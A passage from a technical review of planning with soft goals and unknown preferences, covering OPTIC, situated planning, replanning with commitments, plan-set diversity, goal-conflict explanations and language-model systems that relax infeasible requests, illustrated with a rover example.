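| Apples, blueberries, oranges | 15 days | 13, 0, 0 | 13 | 0.65 |
| Blueberries, oranges, apples | 17 days | 3, 6, 4 | 13 | 0.95 |

The paper gives the longer trip a total of 15 days, but the travel times for that trip add up to 13. With a total of 13 days, the two trips are equally good if each day on the shelf earns the same profit, as the example assumes. The paper also suggests a penalty that grows each day by 1/20 for apples, 1/15 for oranges and 1/10 for blueberries. By that measure, the longer trip is clearly better. A principal who asks only that the fruit arrive fresh has not chosen between these measures.

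OPTIC gives each goal a "collect" action, similar to Keyder and Geffner's, with a cost that depends on when it is applied. Lateness never reduces a penalty, so the planner schedules every action as early as possible. To prune the search, it finds the earliest time each remaining goal could become true and adds up the penalties for those times, which gives an admissible estimate of the remaining cost.

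Gradual penalties make pruning less effective because many unfinished plans might turn out slightly better than the best plan so far, and storing them all can exhaust the computer's memory. OPTIC therefore searches in five stages. If its first plan has a penalty of 80, it initially keeps only unfinished plans that might improve on the best plan so far by at least 40. It then lowers this requirement to 20, 10 and 5, and finally accepts almost any improvement.

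The researchers tested OPTIC on elevator, crew scheduling and manufacturing problems with added deadlines. Searching in stages consistently worked well. Without stages, the planner often found worse plans for the crews and did worst on the manufacturing problems. Replacing each gradual penalty with three fixed steps saved memory but ruled out the best plans for the elevators. Minimising the plan's total duration, the usual aim in planning with time, gave poor plans for crews and manufacturing.

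OPTIC also supports most of PDDL3's preferences about the course of a plan. On the 20 trucks problems with time from the 2006 competition, its plans had a lower penalty than SGPlan's on 11 and a higher one on 7. SGPlan had won that competition, but it solved none of the 20 problems when the researchers added a dummy action that no plan could use. Its success evidently depended on exactly how the competition problems were written.

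### Planning while the clock runs

OPTIC assumes that execution starts at time 0, however long planning takes. In situated planning, time spent searching delays the start, so a planner that searches too long for a better plan may miss the deadlines of the plans it has already found. *Situated Planning with Soft Goals* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2026) presents the first situated planner for soft goals.

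The SGAME method considers several subsets of the goals for each partial plan. For each subset, it estimates how much more search the planner will need to complete the plan, how much utility the plan would forgo, and the latest time execution can start. The estimate of search time is a probability distribution because nobody can know in advance how long the search will take.

In one example, the planner has time to develop only one of two partial plans, and finding no plan has a cost of 100. After 10 units of time, the safe option is certain to produce a plan with a cost of 15. The risky option has an even chance of producing a plan with a cost of 5 and otherwise produces none. Its expected cost is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 100 = 52.5, so the planner chooses the safe option.

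Now suppose the planner has already found a plan with a cost of 20 that it can still start in time if the search fails. The risky option's expected cost falls to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5, and the planner chooses it. The planner is risk-neutral in both cases, but the fallback plan limits what it can lose. Without a fallback, the risky option would be better only if the cost of having no plan were below 25 instead of 100. The principal must therefore supply the cost of having no plan as well as the utilities of the goals.

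Computing exactly how best to use search time is intractable, so SGAME estimates how much expected utility each partial plan would gain per unit of search time and develops the one with the highest rate. Coles and colleagues compared it with an earlier situated planner they had modified to continue searching after finding its first plan. They report the average number of goals missed over five runs for some of the problems on which the planners differed.

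| Problem | Earlier planner | SGAME |
|---|---|---|
| Rovers 5 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Rovers 6 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Rovers 7 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Satellite 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Satellite 5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Satellite 18 | 11.6 | 0.0 |

SGAME did better on five of the six. The table leaves out problems on which the planners did equally well, so these figures probably overstate the average improvement.

### Old commitments as soft goals

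When the world or the goals change during execution, a planner can discard its old plan and start again, but other people or machines may already be relying on it. In 2008, William Cushing, J. Benton and Subbarao Kambhampati proposed treating replanning as a new selection of objectives. Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, classify this as oversubscription planning because the possible goals have different costs and the planner chooses the best set for the new situation.

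In *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues (2013) explain how a plan creates commitments. Another agent may have based its own plans on part of it, or the planner may already have spent resources preparing for something. In one of their examples, a rover called Spirit relies on another, Opportunity, to send Spirit's experimental results to Earth, so Opportunity should take that commitment into account if it changes its plan.

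The method represents each commitment as a soft goal with a penalty for breaking it. If commitments were hard goals, the planner might have no solution, because the change that forced it to replan may also have made some commitments impossible to keep.

Suppose our rover has 12 units of energy and is about to leave for Sample1 and both images, which are together worth 14. The geologists then announce the bonus of 6 for having both Image2 and Sample3, making that pair worth 15. A planner that replans from scratch switches to the pair. But if a laboratory has been promised Sample1 and has already prepared to receive it, and breaking the promise has a penalty of 3, the pair is worth only 12 and the rover keeps its original plan. This calculation requires the principal to put the penalty for a broken promise on the same scale as the value of a rock sample.

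Many earlier methods instead tried to keep the new plan similar to the old one, for example by dropping as few of the old actions as possible. Switching to the pair would drop four of the rover's five actions, and this method would count all four equally, even though the laboratory cares only about Sample1. Similarity is still useful because mission controllers can check a familiar plan more easily.

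Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter!*, expressed both similarity to the old plan and commitments as soft goals so that one planner could handle them. To reward similarity, they added a fact recording each old action that the new plan repeats. For commitments, they recorded whether the plan achieves the promised facts, whichever actions it uses. In simulated warehouse tests, pursuing one aim gave worse results on the other. The tests gave every violation the same weight, so they did not examine what happens when some promises matter much more than others.

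One limitation of choosing goals again from a list, according to Pozanco and colleagues, is that someone must write down every acceptable alternative in advance. In their example, a truck carrying two packages runs low on fuel. It could deliver one package, but it could also leave both at a depot between their destinations, which nobody had listed as a goal. Their 2023 method generates such goals during execution, weighing how far each is from the original goal, how well it fits the actions already taken, and how much it will cost to achieve. The principal no longer has to write the list, but the method relies on the planner's measure of distance matching what the principal would accept as a compromise.

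### New goals that conflict with old ones

In *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026) study an agent that receives more goals while pursuing earlier ones. They write the goals in LTLf, a logic for making statements about finite sequences of states. An example is "the rover eventually takes an image and never enters the sand before then". The solution is a strategy that achieves the goals whatever the environment does.

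When a new goal arrives, the agent needs a strategy that satisfies the old goal over the whole execution, including the past, and the new goal from the present onwards. The method translates each goal into an automaton, as planners do with PDDL3's trajectory preferences, and advances the old goal's automaton to the state it reaches after the history so far. It then combines the automata into a game against the environment. If the agent can force a win, the goals are jointly realisable.

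This problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the goals. Storing the old automata helps in practice. On four types of problem, with an hour for each instance, a program that stored them added 892 of 1,230 goals, while one that rebuilt them each time added 692. In every type of problem, a known strategy could achieve all the goals, so the tests measured speed and never required the agent to give up a goal.

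Demanding certainty is also an attitude to risk. An agent that demands it would refuse the sandy shortcut even with a 99 percent chance of getting through, and would treat any goal that required the shortcut as unrealisable. An agent that maximises expected utility would take the shortcut at those odds.

The method detects conflicts between goals but does not resolve them. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest two options for later work. If all goals are equally important, the agent could look for a maximal realisable subset, meaning one that cannot take another goal without losing the guarantee. This may require solving a new synthesis problem for each of exponentially many combinations. If the principal ranks the goals, the agent can keep the highest-ranked ones that it can achieve together, which is a form of strict priority.

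Suppose the rover has 12 units of energy and has accepted Sample1 and Image1 when a request for Sample3 arrives. It cannot combine Sample3 with either earlier goal, because even Image1 and Sample3 together need 13 units. Sample1 and Image1 therefore form one maximal subset, and Sample3 alone forms another. The rover keeps Sample1 and Image1 if it maximises the number of goals achieved, but drops both for Sample3 if it goes by priority and Sample3 ranks highest.

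## Planners that do not know how much each goal is worth, 2009 to 2026

When a rover receives a request for Sample3 and cannot combine it with Sample1 or Image1, its planner needs weights or a ranking to decide between them. Most planners require the principal to supply these in advance. Since 2009, some researchers have studied how a planner can help a principal who cannot supply them. One group treats the weights as uncertain and offers the principal a few plans to choose from. Another uses no weights and computes which goals conflict, so that the principal can decide what to give up.

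### A small set of plans

Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2009), in *Planning with partial preference models*, observed that planners usually combine objectives such as duration and cost into one function, although the exact trade-off between them is often unknown. They proposed that the planner return several plans and let the user pick one. The set has to be small, because each plan takes time to compute and few people will study a long list.

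The fuller account by Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, considers plans that achieve every goal but differ in time and cost. The unknown is a weight w between 0 and 1, which expresses how much time matters relative to cost. A plan p has the value

V(p, w) = w · time(p) + (1 − w) · cost(p),

and lower values are better. The planner does not know w but has a probability distribution over it, with density h(w). If it has no information at all, it can treat every weight as equally likely. The quality of a set of plans P is its Integrated Convex Preference, a measure borrowed from research on scheduling:

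ICP(P) = ∫ h(w) · min V(p, w) dw, where w runs from 0 to 1 and the minimum is over the plans p in P.

For each possible weight, the formula takes the plan in the set that a user with that weight would choose. The ICP is the average value of those choices, so the planner looks for a set with a low ICP.

In an example with seven plans, only three are ever the best choice.

| Time | Cost | Best if w is |
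|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | below 0.67 |
| 7 | 15 | between 0.67 and 0.77 |
| 4 | 25 | above 0.77 |

Two of the other plans, one with time 6 and cost 22 and the other with time 10 and cost 12, are not beaten on both time and cost by any other plan, but no weight makes either of them the best. If all weights are equally likely, the slowest plan alone has an ICP of 8.5. Adding the fastest plan lowers this to 7.36, and adding the third plan lowers it only to 7.32, so two plans would serve the principal almost as well as all seven.

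The same calculation applies to the rover if the geologists know what each experiment is worth but not what a unit of energy is worth. If a unit is worth k, a plan's net benefit is its utility minus k times the energy it uses. With the original utilities and no battery limit, achieving all four goals is best if k is below 0.9, achieving only Sample1 and Image1 is best if k is between 0.9 and 1.5, and staying at location 0 is best if k is higher. If the geologists consider all values of k from 0 to 2 equally likely, the best single plan has an average net benefit of 4, while a choice among the three plans raises the average to about 6.5.

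If they picked Sample1 with Image1, the planner could also infer that k lies between 0.9 and 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues suggest updating the distribution this way after each choice, but leave it for later work.

Other methods for uncertain preferences return a single plan and guard against the worst case. *Generating Diverse Plans to Handle Unknown and Partially Known User Preferences*, a 2012 manuscript by Nguyen, Do and colleagues, contrasts its approach with minimax regret, which chooses the plan whose largest possible shortfall from the best plan is smallest. When the exchange rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2, this rule selects Sample1 with both images, which is never more than 8 below the best plan. But no exchange rate makes that plan the best, so geologists who knew their rate would always prefer another.

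### Finding the set and testing it

Nguyen and colleagues tried several ways to build a set of plans. The simplest draws weights at random from the distribution and runs an ordinary planner once for each. This can waste most of the runs, because different weights can lead to the same plan, as every weight below 0.67 does in the seven-plan example. Another method adds plans one at a time, searching each time for the plan that would lower the ICP most. Its results depend heavily on the first plan. If that is one of the two plans that are never best, the second plan added may be the other one. A hybrid method uses three random weights to find starting plans and then extends the set.

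The tests used 60 problems from three transport domains, and each method could return up to ten plans in ten minutes. With all weights equally likely, random sampling achieved a better ICP on 56 problems than the same planner searching for varied plans without using the distribution. The hybrid method did better than that baseline on 57. It did better than random sampling on 37 problems and tied on six, but it often did worse on the largest problems, where finding the three starting plans took most of the time.

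These results show that searching for plan sets with a low ICP finds them, but not how well those sets would serve real users, because nobody chose among the plans and the experimenters supplied the distributions. A user whose actual weight the distribution treated as unlikely might find no suitable plan in the set.

The method also requires a complete list of the attributes that matter and assumes that the trade-off between any two of them does not depend on the rest. Nguyen and colleagues' counterexample is a passenger who would pay more for a non-stop flight at night than during the day. The time needed to compute the measure also grows roughly exponentially with the number of objectives. Their experiments had two objectives, while a problem with twenty soft goals of unknown utility would have twenty.

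A weighted sum cannot represent a sharp limit either. Suppose the planner has drawn up its three plans, and the geologists then learn that the battery holds only 12 units. The plan for all four goals is now impossible. The most valuable plan within that limit, Sample1 with both images, is not in the set because it is not the best plan at any exchange rate.

### Variety when the planner knows nothing

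For a principal who has preferences but has revealed none of them, Nguyen and colleagues have the planner look for plans that differ as much as possible. If A(p) is the set of actions in plan p, the distance between two plans is

δ(p, q) = 1 − |A(p) ∩ A(q)| / |A(p) ∪ A(q)|.

Identical sets of actions have a distance of 0, and sets with nothing in common have a distance of 1. Other distance measures compare the states the plans pass through or how their actions support one another. The reasoning is that plans with different actions are less likely to be equally good to the principal, so a varied set is more likely to include a good one.

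With 12 units of energy, the rover can take Sample1 and both images, or Image2 and Sample3. The two plans contain eight different actions between them and share only one, taking Image2, so their distance is 0.875. This pair is useful to offer, but if the rover skips Image2 in the second plan and drives straight to Sample3, the distance rises to 1. The measure therefore gives a higher score to a pair in which one plan misses an image that the rover could have taken.

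*Behaviour Planning* (2024) criticises such measures for reducing everything the user cares about to a single number, which cannot explain how two plans differ. Its method builds varied sets of plans using features that the user defines. For the rover, the features could be which samples it collects, so the planner would not count a different route to the same samples as a new option. The user has to specify which differences matter, but not how much they matter.

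### Conflicts in place of weights

In *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, Eifler and Hoffmann (2020) give the soft goals no utilities. They assume that the principal's preferences are hard to elicit and that no utility function can express them. One of their examples is a mission control centre where the plan must satisfy researchers from different fields. The planner therefore shows the principal what is possible, an approach that Smith had advocated in 2012 under the name "planning as an iterative process".

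The basic method comes from *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020). When a user asks why a plan leaves out certain goals, the planner lists the other goals that the user would have to give up to achieve the omitted ones. It finds these by computing the conflicts among the goals.

Let G be the set of soft goals. A subset of G is solvable if some plan within the cost bound achieves all its members, along with any hard goals.

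- A **minimal unsolvable subset** is a set C ⊆ G that is not solvable, although every proper subset of C is.
- A **minimal correction set** is a set R ⊆ G such that G without R is solvable, but G without R′ is not solvable for any proper subset R′ of R.

The following sets result for the rover at three cost bounds.

| Cost bound | Minimal unsolvable subsets | Minimal correction sets |
|---|---|---|
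| 12 | {Image1, Sample3}, {Sample1, Sample3} | {Sample3}, {Sample1, Image1} |
| 14 | {Sample1, Sample3}, {Image1, Image2, Sample3} | {Sample3}, {Sample1, Image1}, {Sample1, Image2} |
| 16 | {Sample1, Image2, Sample3} | {Sample1}, {Image2}, {Sample3} |

Image1 and Sample3 together need 13 units, and Sample1 and Sample3 need 15, so neither pair fits within a bound of 12. The geologists can resolve both conflicts by dropping Sample3. If they keep it, they must drop both Image1 and Sample1.

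A correction must remove at least one goal from every conflict. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and the minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal unsolvable subsets. Research on diagnosis used this kind of reasoning earlier, in Raymond Reiter's 1987 algorithm for finding minimal sets of faults that explain why a circuit misbehaves. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Grastien, Haslum and Thiébaux, 2023) discusses this algorithm and gives a more general version. There, a conflict is a set of assumptions that cannot all be true, so any diagnosis must reject at least one.

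With a bound of 12, the two corrections leave the rover with either Sample1, Image1 and Image2, or Sample3 and Image2. The same two outcomes remained when the geologists had stated only a list of goals. The analysis finds them without further information about preferences, and it shows the geologists that they only have to choose between Sample3 and the pair of Sample1 and Image1.

### Questions about a plan

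Planning then becomes a cycle. The user selects some soft goals to enforce, and the planner looks for a plan that achieves at least those. If it finds one, the user can ask why the plan does not achieve a particular goal, then change the selection and try again.

To answer, the planner takes each minimal unsolvable subset made up only of the goals in question and goals that the current plan achieves. It removes the goals in question and reports the smallest sets that remain. Suppose the current plan achieves Sample1 and both images, and the geologists ask about Sample3. The two conflicts leave {Sample1} and {Image1}, so the rover must give up both goals to achieve Sample3. If a single conflict left a set of two goals, giving up either would be enough. An interface has to make this difference clear, and in the first user study all participants said the display of answers needed improvement.

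Goals can also concern what happens during a plan, like PDDL3's trajectory preferences. Eifler and Hoffmann's example has two trucks, five packages and eleven goals, with ten conflicts among the goals. In one conflict, the red truck cannot avoid a certain road if packages 0 and 2 must travel in the same truck. Another is purely logical, since a package cannot end up at both the post office and the packing station.

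### Computing all the conflicts

The planner computes all the conflicts in advance so that it can answer any question without delay. It explores states within the cost bound and records the solvable sets of goals it finds to which no other goal can be added. It abandons a state when it estimates that no continuation could extend the recorded sets.

For the rover with 12 units, the search ends with the goal sets {Sample1, Image1, Image2} and {Image2, Sample3}. The goals missing from each set make up its correction set, which is {Sample3} for the first and {Sample1, Image1} for the second. The planner then applies the hitting-set relation in reverse to find the conflicts, which are the minimal sets containing at least one goal from each correction set. These are {Sample1, Sample3} and {Image1, Sample3}.

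The number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals. If a plan can achieve any nine of twenty goals but never ten, each of the 184,756 sets of ten is a conflict. The search also takes a lot of computation because it cannot stop at one good plan. Later in 2020, *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, by Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, made this much faster with new pruning methods and symbolic search, but exact computation remained feasible only for relatively small problems.

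In 2024, Eifler, Fišer and colleagues proposed an approximation in *Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations* that uses a learned policy, a neural network that suggests an action in each state. The planner considers only plans that stay close to the policy's suggestions. One version allows a plan to depart from the suggestions at most r times. Another allows any action whose probability under the policy is within r of the highest.

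Every goal combination that the planner reports as solvable is solvable, but the planner may miss plans and therefore report conflicts that are too strong. Suppose the policy sends the rover to location 1 for Sample1 and Image1 and then to location 2. With r = 0, the planner finds no plan that collects Sample3, so it reports {Sample3} as a conflict by itself, as if the goal were impossible. The true conflicts are {Sample1, Sample3} and {Image1, Sample3}. Allowing one different action lets the rover drive to location 3 first, and the false conflict disappears if the policy takes the sample there. Increasing r makes the user wait longer, but a user who does not increase it would give up a goal unnecessarily.

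Eifler and colleagues tested the approximation on 12 domains, with cost bounds of 50 and 75 percent of the best known cost of achieving all the goals. One domain models unloading aircraft parts at Airbus, where exact computation is infeasible for problems of realistic size. In every domain, the planner could allow up to three different actions and still finish at least as many problems as the exact method.

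They measured accuracy by the share of all goal subsets that the planner recognised as solvable. On problems small enough for the exact method, stopping an exhaustive search early was more accurate than the policy for the same time spent in 9 of the 12 domains. The policy was more useful on larger problems. In four domains, the version that counts different actions had recognised on average more than twice as many solvable subsets as the interrupted search after 30 minutes. Nobody knows how complete these results are, because the exact answers for the larger problems are unknown.

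### Do the explanations help?

Eifler and Hoffmann's first user study had six participants, all planning researchers from their own group. They worked on the delivery problem with two trucks and had ten attempts to find a good combination of goals. Only three could ask questions. Each goal had a utility from 1 to 3, and the highest possible total was 14. The three who could ask questions all reached 9, after an average of 6.3 attempts. The other three averaged 7.3, or 8.5 without one who gave up after five attempts. A study of this size can reveal problems with an interface, but differences between groups of three could easily be due to chance.

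*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) later reported a much larger study, with 100 crowd workers in each of three domains. Participants with access to the explanations found better trade-offs between the goals than those without. This is the best evidence that knowing which goals conflict helps people find good combinations.

Eifler and Hoffmann acknowledge that assigning utilities contradicts their premise that no utility function can express the user's preferences. They assigned utilities anyway because participants have no real preferences about imaginary packages, and because the experimenters could use a score to reward good plans.

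### Asking about conflicts in conversation

In March 2026, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, added language models to the process. One model classifies the user's question and matches it to goals, a conventional program looks up the conflicts and corrections, and another model puts the result into words. If a parent who has planned to take the children to a match asks how to find time to cook dinner, the system treats this as a request for corrections and replies that the parent would have to cancel the match. Another model suggests questions, because people in a pilot study often did not know what to ask.

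The models represent which goals conflict but not what each goal is worth to the user. They can therefore be used to show what the user would have to give up, but not to recommend the best combination. The user makes the choice, unlike in systems where a language model decides which requirements to relax.

Fouilhé and colleagues compared this interface with one that offered fixed questions and template-based answers. The 131 participants, none of them planning experts, had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. The problem had 224 conflicts, 313 correction sets and 19 goals, each with an assigned utility. The best combination of goals had a utility of 27, and participants earned a larger bonus the closer they came to it.

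| | Language models | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average best utility, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants who reached 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Average time in minutes | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Average questions asked | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in utility was not statistically significant, but participants who used the language models rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. They asked half as many questions, but one question could cover many goals, and their questions led to an average of 41.7 lookups.

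Within the language-model group, participants who asked more questions tended to achieve higher utility, with a correlation of 0.33, but there was no such relationship in the template group. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversations help people who make use of them. It could also mean that more motivated participants both asked more and planned better, since participants chose how many questions to ask.

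The system correctly identified both the type of question and the goals in 91 of the 100 questions the researchers checked. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model released in April 2025, so more recent models would probably make fewer mistakes. The researchers did not measure how accurately the system described conflicts. Errors there could be more serious, because a user cannot easily tell when an explanation leaves out a conflict or includes one that does not exist.

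### Good scores and preferred plans

In all three studies, participants succeeded by finding a combination of goals that scored highly under values the experimenters had chosen. The results support the claim that explanations help people understand which goals can be achieved together, but they do not establish that people end up with plans they prefer, because participants did not have to work out what they wanted.

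The assigned utilities also made human judgement unnecessary. The researchers had computed all 313 correction sets for the family's afternoon before the study began, so a program could have added up the utility lost under each one and found the best almost immediately. Participants had to find it by trying options and asking questions. The best correction was not obvious, because it dropped six activities, including a drink with friends, which had the highest utility of any activity.

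An important reason to plan in repeated steps is that people's preferences can change along the way, but fixed scores don't allow for this. The parent might realise, after seeing several possible afternoons, that a drink with friends matters more than a clean house, and the studies would count this as a mistake. Eifler and Hoffmann suggest that participants should ideally have preferences of their own, as students do when they choose courses for the next term. Researchers could then ask them later whether they still preferred their chosen timetable to the alternatives.

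### Guessing preferences or asking for decisions

A planner that returns a set of plans relies on a guess about the principal's preferences, but it requires little work from the principal. Nguyen and colleagues chose this approach partly because each plan takes a lot of computation, so having the principal criticise one plan after another may be impractical. However, the principal sees only the plans that the planner's assumptions favour, and cannot tell from them what a different distribution of preferences would have produced.

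Conflict analysis assumes much less about preferences. The conflicts at a bound of 12 are the same whether Sample3 is worth 7 or 70, so they remain correct if the geologists change their minds about its value. The main assumption is that the principal would always rather achieve another goal, because the corrections give up as little as possible. If Sample1 and Image1 are such close duplicates that the geologists want only one of them, no minimal correction leads to the outcome they prefer.

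The drawback is that the principal has to make every decision the planner leaves open. The geologists can easily choose between two corrections, but nobody would want to compare 313. Most participants in the 2026 study did not find the best one, even though they knew exactly what each goal was worth.

Knowing something about the weights can shorten the list even if it doesn't settle the choice. At a bound of 14, the rover's three corrections leave Sample1 with both images, Image2 with Sample3, or Image1 with Sample3. If the geologists can say only that Image1 is worth more than Image2, other things being equal, the planner can drop the second option and ask them to compare the other two.

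## Language models deciding which requirements to relax, 2024 to 2026

People usually make requests in words, without assigning utilities to each requirement. Someone might ask a travel assistant for a direct flight and a four-star hotel near the beach for under $600. Each condition reads like a hard goal, so if no trip meets them all, the assistant must report failure or relax a requirement. Since 2024, researchers have built systems in which a language model helps make this choice. Relaxing a requirement without evidence of the user's priorities would be a guess, so some systems ask the user what to give up, while others infer from the user's words which requirement matters least.

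### Noticing that a request is impossible

Before a system can choose what to relax, it has to notice that the request is impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., October 2026) measured how often language models do this without a planner's help. Four models attempted 50 planning tasks written in plain language, ten of them unsolvable, after being told how to declare a task unsolvable. They did so in only 32 of 360 attempts at the unsolvable tasks (9 percent), and wrongly gave up in 1 of 1,440 attempts at the solvable ones. When the same model also criticised each proposed action before the agent took it, the agents recognised none of the unsolvable tasks.

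The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The researchers deliberately chose models without training in extended reasoning, and newer models can do much better. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, August 2026) tested gemma4:31b on 77 problems such as seating and timetabling, 14 of them impossible. The model invented solutions to 3 of the 14 when it answered directly, but recognised all 14 as impossible when it reasoned step by step first. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them does not measure progress between models, but Sarkar's results show that a language model can sometimes detect infeasibility reliably without a solver.

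### Solvers that name the conflict

A solver can prove that a set of constraints has no solution, but the proof applies to the user's request only if the request was translated into constraints accurately. In April 2024, Hao, Zhang and colleagues used this approach for travel planning in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*.

1. A language model translates the request into constraints, written as program code.
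2. A solver called Z3 searches for a plan that satisfies all of them.
3. If no plan exists, Z3 returns a core, meaning a set of constraints that conflict.
4. The language model looks up relevant facts, such as available flights, and suggests a change.
5. The user accepts, refuses or explains a preference, and the model revises the code and runs the solver again.

In one example, Z3 reports a problem with the first flight. The model finds that there are no flights from St. Petersburg to Rockford and suggests another destination.

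Hao and colleagues tested the repair process with GPT-4 on two sets of impossible requests, 39 for Christmas trips and 12 adapted from an existing benchmark. One simulated user accepted every suggestion, and each of the others refused to change one thing, such as the budget. Within ten rounds, the system found a feasible plan for an average of 79 percent of the first set and 85 percent of the second. Without the solver, it succeeded on about 25 percent of each set. On the Christmas trips, the success rate was 90 percent for the user who accepted everything and 59 percent for the one with a fixed budget. Any feasible plan counted as a success, even if the user who accepted everything gave up the most important requirement.

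A core shows which requirements conflict but not which one to drop, and it may be only one of several conflicts. Sarkar finds a core by removing one constraint at a time and leaving it out if the rest still conflict. For the rover with 12 units of energy, trying to remove the goals in the order Sample1, Image1, Image2, Sample3 leaves the core {Image1, Sample3}. Trying to remove Image1 first leaves {Sample1, Sample3}.

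Repairing one core at a time can therefore lose a goal unnecessarily. Suppose the geologists see the first core and give up Image1, worth 4, to keep Sample3, worth 7. The solver then reports the second core, and they give up Sample3 to keep Sample1, worth 8. This leaves Sample1 and Image2, worth 10 together. The rover now has enough energy for Image1, which would bring the total to 14. To avoid this loss, a system can check at the end whether any dropped goal fits again, or compute all the minimal corrections before asking the geologists to choose.

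Sarkar's experiments also show that a model may make a problem solvable by dropping a real requirement. When the solver found no solution to a problem that deepseek-v3.2 had translated, the model could revise its constraints up to three times. It returned false solutions to 11 of the 14 impossible problems when told only that no solution existed, but to only one when given the core.

One problem was to colour four points with three colours so that no two neighbours matched, where every point neighboured every other. Without the core, the model weakened the rule about neighbours and gave two of them the same colour. When it was given the core, it kept the rule and reported that the problem was impossible. The core probably does not explain the whole difference, because the same message also told the model to leave the constraints unchanged if the problem was truly impossible. With either form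 of feedback, gemma4:31b returned no false solutions.

### Asking the user or guessing

Some systems find a conflict and then leave the choice to the user. *A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery* (October 2026) describes one that handles requests for computing services. For each conflict, a language model proposes at least one repair, favouring the smallest change that works. The user sees the options for all current conflicts together and chooses among them. The model still influences the result because it writes the options.

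Other systems let the language model choose what to relax. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (March 2026), a solver isolates a minimal set of conflicting constraints in a drone's mission. For each event that cannot happen as requested, a language model chooses whether to relax the condition or its timing. For example, a drone that cannot reach an inspection point by noon might stop short of it or arrive late. The model is given the original task, but if that doesn't suggest which change the operator would prefer, it has to guess.

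### Inferring the least important requirement

*AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, January 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether a model can infer from a conversation which requirement matters least to a user. A simulated user wants a car from a catalogue. The make, body style, transmission and driven wheels are fixed, and the user has two or four other requirements that no car fully meets. The model asks about these requirements, drops the least important one and recommends a car. Each of the 122 requests has hidden weights that determine the right requirement to drop and the best car among those that remain. GPT-5 wrote a description of each user from the weights, and the simulated user answers from that description.

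Kurmaz compares three ways of inferring importance.

- **Local weighting** gives each requirement a score from 0 to 1, based only on the user's answer about it.
- **Global weighting** reads the whole conversation and then divides a total weight of 1 among the requirements.
- **Pairwise ranking** asks the model which of two requirements matters more, for every pair and in both orders, and counts the wins.

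In one sample conversation, the user wants a Chevrolet extended-cab pickup. The table uses invented numbers to show how two of the methods might rank the requirements.

| Requirement | How the user describes it | Local weight | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of at most $24,515 | A must-have | 1.0 | 3 |
| Large size | A strong preference, with a little room to compromise | 0.7 | 2 |
| At least 20 highway miles per gallon | A "nice floor" rather than a hard line | 0.4 | 1 |
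| Flex-fuel engine | A nice-to-have, and the user is flexible | 0.2 | 0 |

Both methods would drop the flex-fuel engine. The order of the last two requirements is less certain because the user calls both "nice". Local weighting scores each phrase separately, while global weighting and pairwise ranking can compare the two.

Kurmaz also tested two baselines that ignore preferences. The greedy baseline drops the requirement whose removal leaves the fewest cars, but at least one, to stay close to the original request. If removing the price limit left two trucks and removing the fuel requirement left nine, it would remove the price limit, even though that is the user's one must-have. The other baseline copies the solver-based design of Hao and colleagues and has no way to determine which requirement matters least.

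The clearest test is the set of requests with four requirements where dropping any one requirement would make a car available. The table gives the percentage of requests in which each system dropped the least important requirement.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local weighting | 55.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| Global weighting | 40.0 | 42.5 | 22.5 |
| Pairwise ranking | 12.5 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
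| Greedy baseline | 12.5 | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| Solver-style baseline | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Choosing at random would be right 25 percent of the time, and only three of the fifteen combinations did better. The solver-style baseline recommended a car for every request but almost never dropped the right requirement. Pairwise ranking did poorly partly because the system often failed to record a requirement during the conversation. With Qwen3-8B, the incomplete query still matched some cars in 30 percent of the requests, so the system dropped nothing in those cases. When users had only two requirements, the best result was 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for choosing at random.

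In the remaining requests, a car became available only if one particular requirement of the four was dropped, and Kurmaz always gave that requirement the lowest weight. A system that recorded the requirements correctly could therefore find the answer by dropping each one in turn, without any information about the user's preferences. No method was right more than 66 percent of the time, so many of the errors must have come from recording the requirements incorrectly.

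Kurmaz then trained Qwen3-8B on part of the benchmark. On the held-out requests, global weighting dropped the right requirement 56 percent of the time, up from 40 percent, and local weighting did so 52 percent of the time, up from 44 percent. Local weighting more often both dropped the right requirement and recommended the right car, at 48 percent compared with 36 percent for global weighting. The test set had only about 25 requests, so the difference between 52 and 56 percent is a single request.

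These small models are far behind the best ones available in 2026, which would probably score higher. They also had unusually clear evidence of each requirement's importance. GPT-5 was instructed to describe each requirement with phrases such as "must-have" or "nice-to-have", according to its weight. In the pickup conversation, the system also asked how important fuel economy was, so that weight came partly from the answer. Real users often list requirements without ranking them. A model can still produce a weight for each one, but the weight may be a guess, and readers could not tell this from the number alone.

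### Preferences turned into hard constraints

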